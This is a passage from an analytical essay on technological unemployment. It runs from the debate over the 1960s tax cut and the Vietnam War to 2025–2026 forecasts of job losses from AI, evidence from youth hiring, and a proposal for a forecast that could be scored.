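By 1966 economists were citing the fall in unemployment as proof that the structuralists were wrong. Killingsworth objected in 1979 that they were crediting the tax cut with everything that happened after it. The unemployment rate fell by 2.1 percentage points between early 1964 and its low point in 1969, and he attributed 1.6 of those points to other causes.

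Killingsworth calculated that the Vietnam War lowered the unemployment rate by 0.9 percentage points, because the armed forces took young men out of the civilian workforce and the war led others to enrol as full-time students. Job and training programmes lowered it by another 0.5 points, partly because they grew and partly because in 1965 the government began to count people in some of them as employed. In the 1930s it had counted people in similar programmes as unemployed. Another change of definition in 1967 lowered the rate by 0.2 points. Without these three things, he calculated, unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9%.

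Killingsworth was right that the tax cut did not produce the whole fall in unemployment, and the change of definition is a plain statistical correction. But his figures are for 1969, and the Council had nearly reached its target by the end of 1965. The 1967 change of definition came too late to explain that, and the large build-up of troops in Vietnam began only in the second half of 1965. Unemployment was already 4.7% in the spring of that year, slightly below the level where he thought it would have stopped. The early job programmes might account for the difference, but the war's effect on the workforce can explain little of it.

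The estimate also leaves out the war's effect on demand, since the government was buying weapons and supplies as well as drafting men. Killingsworth reported that defence industries provided about half of the new blue-collar jobs created between 1965 and 1968. This weakens the case for the tax cut, as he intended, because the 0.5 of a point left over in his calculation has to cover war spending too, so on his figures the tax cut contributed even less. But the defence jobs support the Council's broader claim that more spending would put people to work, whatever their schooling. In 1965 Bell had quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed unemployment would survive another war like Korea, and it largely disappeared during this one.

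Even the military draft fits the Council's view better than Killingsworth acknowledged. When the army takes a man who has a job, unemployment falls only if an unemployed person can replace him. If the unemployed had been unable to do the available jobs, those jobs would have stayed vacant. Some of them needed little training, so there could still have been a shortage of skills elsewhere.

On balance, the evidence favours the Council of Economic Advisers' explanation of the high unemployment of the early 1960s. Its claim that a tax cut alone could bring the rate to 4% is plausible but unproven, because the Vietnam War began to expand before unemployment fell that far. The late 1960s also could not show whether unemployment would have stayed that low in peacetime.

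### The return of unemployment in the 1970s

Unemployment rose from that low as the war wound down. In March 1970 a government economist called a rise to about 4% "transitional", but unemployment kept rising. An average of 2.8 million people were unemployed in 1969, and 5.7 million over the 1970s up to 1978. In July 1978 a later chairman of the Council said that the government must attack unemployment through "specific structural problems". Killingsworth pointed out that this was almost the exact opposite of Heller's position.

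The totals make the change look bigger than it was, because the workforce had grown. The latest unemployment rate was 5.6% when Heller testified in October 1963 and 5.7% when his successor spoke in 1978. In 1975, about 86 million people had jobs, within about 3% of the commission's projection, but unemployment was 8.5% instead of the assumed 3%, partly because more people than expected wanted work.

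In the 1970s, the government still had not found a way to keep peacetime unemployment at 4%, which the Council and the commission had hoped it could do. High inflation made this harder, because more spending might have raised prices further. Killingsworth thought structural problems had existed all along, hidden by the war and the new definitions, though he conceded that the totals did not prove it.

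They are even weaker evidence against automation. *Kennedy Johnson Tax Cuts* (2020), a history by the advocacy group Reviving Growth Keynesianism, points out that the decade also brought oil shocks and a slowdown in productivity growth. If machines had been replacing workers faster than before, as the Triple Revolution committee expected, output per hour should have grown faster too.

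## What does this record say about forecasts of unemployment from AI?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, that is, between May 2026 and May 2030 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so a rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work.

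### Current forecasts

Amodei gave a range and a deadline, which is more than Slichter did in 1928 when he called technological unemployment permanent. The forecast is still hard to judge right or wrong. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so unemployment of 5% in May 2030 would not strictly contradict the warning. Unemployment of 10% would not confirm it either, because the rate has risen that high for other reasons, reaching 10% in 2009 after a financial crisis and nearly 15% in April 2020 during the pandemic.

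Amodei's reasoning has since shifted, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg 2026). In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. In May Amodei was more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time, and each person produces ten times as much. This is close to McCulloch's cotton example of 1821, and it also depends on how much demand grows when prices fall. If costs and prices fall by 90%, a demand elasticity of 1 keeps all 100 workers in their jobs, but an elasticity of 0.5 keeps only about 32. In June Amodei said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In Lichtenberg's account, 10–20% is still the only figure Amodei has given for unemployment.

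Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, predicted in July 2026 that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. Testing this forecast against June's rate of 4.2% requires only a number for "noticeably" and a way to tell whether AI caused any increase. McCrory and Amodei could both be right, since unemployment could stay low until July 2027 and still reach 10% by May 2030.

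The most carefully specified forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 people with a record of unusually accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and were given written rules for resolving each question. On average, the economists saw a 14% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, they expected participation to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and experts attributed roughly half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Even with rapid progress, then, they expected AI to remove about as many jobs by 2050 as Amodei's lower figure implies by 2030. The survey closed in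 February 2026, and AI has improved quickly since, so the respondents might now think rapid progress more likely.

The survey's forecast of labour force participation in 2030 will be easy to check, but the result may show little about AI's effect. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the survey's range after rapid AI progress as 54.7% to 62.3%. Participation was already within that range in November 2026, at 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). An ageing population could keep it there even if AI had no effect.

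Some widely quoted numbers come from scenarios, not forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for Anthropic, models three possible paths to 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, the only one to reach Amodei's range, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9%.

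### The case from history, and its limits

In both American debates, pessimists blamed much of the existing unemployment on machines. Unemployment fell steeply once spending rose, even though employers kept the machines. According to *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023), new technology has come with more new jobs than lost ones over the past two hundred years, though many workers became unemployed along the way. Economists in the Karger survey gave historical patterns as one reason for expecting little change.

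The earlier pessimists blamed machines for unemployment that a slump had caused. Amodei is not making that mistake, because unemployment was only a little over 4% in May 2025, when he gave his warning. Low unemployment now doesn't refute a warning about 2030 either. The rate was about as low in 1928, the year before the Depression began, although machines were not the main cause of that slump.

Two failed alarms are also very little evidence. A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen next time by adding one to the number of times it has happened and dividing by the number of trials plus two. Mass technological unemployment occurred during neither of the two American debates, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or one in four. This is not a literal forecast for AI, which is not a repeat of 1930s machinery, but it shows how weak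 a precedent two cases make. Both cases also come from one country, and war cut both short.

Schneider and Vipond argue that forecasters should compare technologies of similar scale. An economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern statistical methods still could not have predicted the following century. They think the First Industrial Revolution may be the only real precedent for AI, because machines then replaced human muscle and dexterity across many trades at once. But choosing that precedent assumes AI will be equally disruptive, which is the point in dispute.

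### Spinners and bootmakers

Even the Industrial Revolution gives mixed evidence. In 1770 about 700,000 people in Britain, 8% of the population, spun yarn by hand, nearly all of them women. By 1830 machines had raised output per worker more than a hundredfold, so Britain would have had to sell over a hundred times as much yarn to keep all the spinners at work. The new factories employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and over half of those workers were men and boys.

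In Past & Present, Benjamin Schneider uses the replies of 1,563 parishes to a government survey in the 1830s. Women had little or irregular work in 34% of the parishes and none in 14%. Population growth contributed to the shortage, but a number of parishes named the loss of spinning as a cause without being asked. Schneider calls this loss the largest example of technological unemployment yet studied, but also atypical, because few technologies have replaced such a common job or raised productivity so much.

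The damage from spinning machines took decades to show. Workers attacked the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing them. But in his survey of the poor, published in 1797, the social commentator Frederick Eden reported only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Someone who predicted in 1772 that machines would leave many women short of work would have seemed wrong 25 years later, but right after 62 years.

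Hillary Vipond's research on English bootmaking supports the opposite conclusion. Mechanisation removed 152,000 artisanal jobs, but the industry gained 144,000 others, a net loss of only 8,000. The old trade shrank mostly because young men stopped entering it, so much of the adjustment happened without anyone losing a job, though young men lost a trade they might have joined.

### Whether AI is different

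Compensation puts people back to work only if people get the new jobs. Schneider and Vipond report that some participants in the current debate argue that AI will outcompete human labour everywhere and will also do the new work it creates. In that case, customers would still spend the money that cheaper goods saved them, but machines would make whatever they bought with it.

Theobald and Boggs argued as early as 1964 that machines would fill the new jobs as well, and they were wrong about the years that followed. But computers then could do very little of the work people did, so their error is much weaker evidence against the same argument about systems that can already write software and answer customers.

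The extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* assumes a limited version of the argument, in which AI creates "essentially no new knowledge tasks for people". Plenty of other work remains because the model leaves out advanced robots. Work would run out only if machines took over physical jobs too. Wages outside cognitive occupations end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, while cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower. Unemployment rises because a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. This is structural unemployment much as Killingsworth described it, except that the educated workers are now the ones in the wrong occupations.

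The model may also underestimate the danger because it leaves out how people who lose their jobs can cut their spending and so put others out of work. This effect was central to the Triple Revolution committee's fears.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan replied to forecasts of sudden upheaval. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come slowly because people and organisations change slowly. Consistent with this, McCrory found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, handles every task, and complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its errors. Karger and colleagues also cite research showing that powerful technologies can take decades to affect a whole economy.

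Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will cause 10% unemployment by 2030, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger altogether, since spinning machines took decades to spread and the spinners still lost their work. Slow adoption helps most when workers can retire from a shrinking trade and young people can enter a growing one, as in bootmaking.

Better AI models may not end the disagreement over unemployment from AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts differed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive. Economists in the 1930s similarly could all see the machines but disagreed about whether prices and spending would adjust.

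### The labour market in 2026

The clearest sign of trouble so far is among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers in records from the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest.

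Experienced workers showed no such gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. As in bootmaking, employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of it opened before ChatGPT's release, and it is smaller in national surveys. Danish research cited by Karger and colleagues found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

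McCrory, using government statistics, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers in exposed jobs compared with other workers. The two findings are compatible because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not appear under any occupation. If employers stop hiring beginners, McCrory's measure can miss much of the effect.

Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. In October 2026, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study that made news in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

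*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the workforce, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. Suppose 620 out of 1,000 adults are in the workforce and 25 of them are unemployed, a rate of 4.0%. If 10 of the 25 stop looking for work, the rate drops to 2.5% although nobody has found a job. The workforce had shrunk by a million over the year, but near-zero net immigration contributed to that, so the decline is not evidence that people gave up looking for work because of AI.

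These figures show that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, but they cannot rule it out for 2030. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is spreading, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

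### How definitions decide the score

Whether AI has already caused technological unemployment depends partly on what the term means, and economists seldom define it. Küsters and Schneider read 133 articles from leading economics journals that used the term. The authors treated technological unemployment as possible in 97 of them and denied it in only 4. These counts are weak evidence of a consensus, because 85 of the articles don't define the term. Only 3 discuss it purely as permanent and 30 purely as temporary, while 95 don't indicate how long it lasts. Some authors meant a rise in a country's unemployment rate, and others meant job losses in one occupation.

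In 36 articles the authors said or implied that technological unemployment had happened, and their most common example was the United States in the 1920s or 1930s. Clothing cutters lost their jobs in those years, but Alexopoulos and Cohen found no significant fall in total employment. The period of the first debate therefore counts as a case of technological unemployment if the test is what happened to particular workers, but probably not if it is the national unemployment rate.

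The same problem affects Amodei's forecast, which covers both displacement and unemployment. Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed below 10%, if young people found other work or stayed in education. Amodei would then be right about displacement but wrong about unemployment.

### A forecast that could be resolved

A usable forecast has to settle these questions in advance. For example:

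> There is a 5% chance that the US unemployment rate will average 10% or more over any six consecutive months between December 2026 and May 2030.

Unemployment here means the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted monthly rate. The 5% probability is only an example, but a forecaster who states a probability can be scored. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If unemployment never reaches the threshold, a forecaster who gave a 5% probability scores 0.0025 and one who gave 50% scores 0.25. If it does reach the threshold, they score about 0.90 and 0.25.

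Four rules cover the problems that spoiled earlier forecasts:

- If people stop looking for work, the unemployment rate will miss them. A companion forecast should therefore ask whether the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs will fall 5 percentage points below its November 2026 level, again averaged over six months.
- If the armed forces grow by more than 500,000 before unemployment reaches the threshold, the forecast is void, because a military build-up can lower the rate, as Killingsworth argued of the Vietnam War.
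- If the Bureau changes its definition of unemployment, the December 2026 definition still applies, and the Bureau's own estimate of the difference is used to adjust the new figures.
- If there is a recession, the forecast still stands, but a rate of 10% does not by itself show that AI was responsible.

A second forecast should attribute a fall in employment to AI only if the percentage fall is at least twice as large in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed fifth, using exposure ratings fixed in December 2026. Recent recessions had a different pattern, with heavy losses among builders and factory workers after 2008 and among restaurant and hotel staff in 2020. Excluding recessions would be a mistake, because AI could cause one if enough displaced workers stopped spending.
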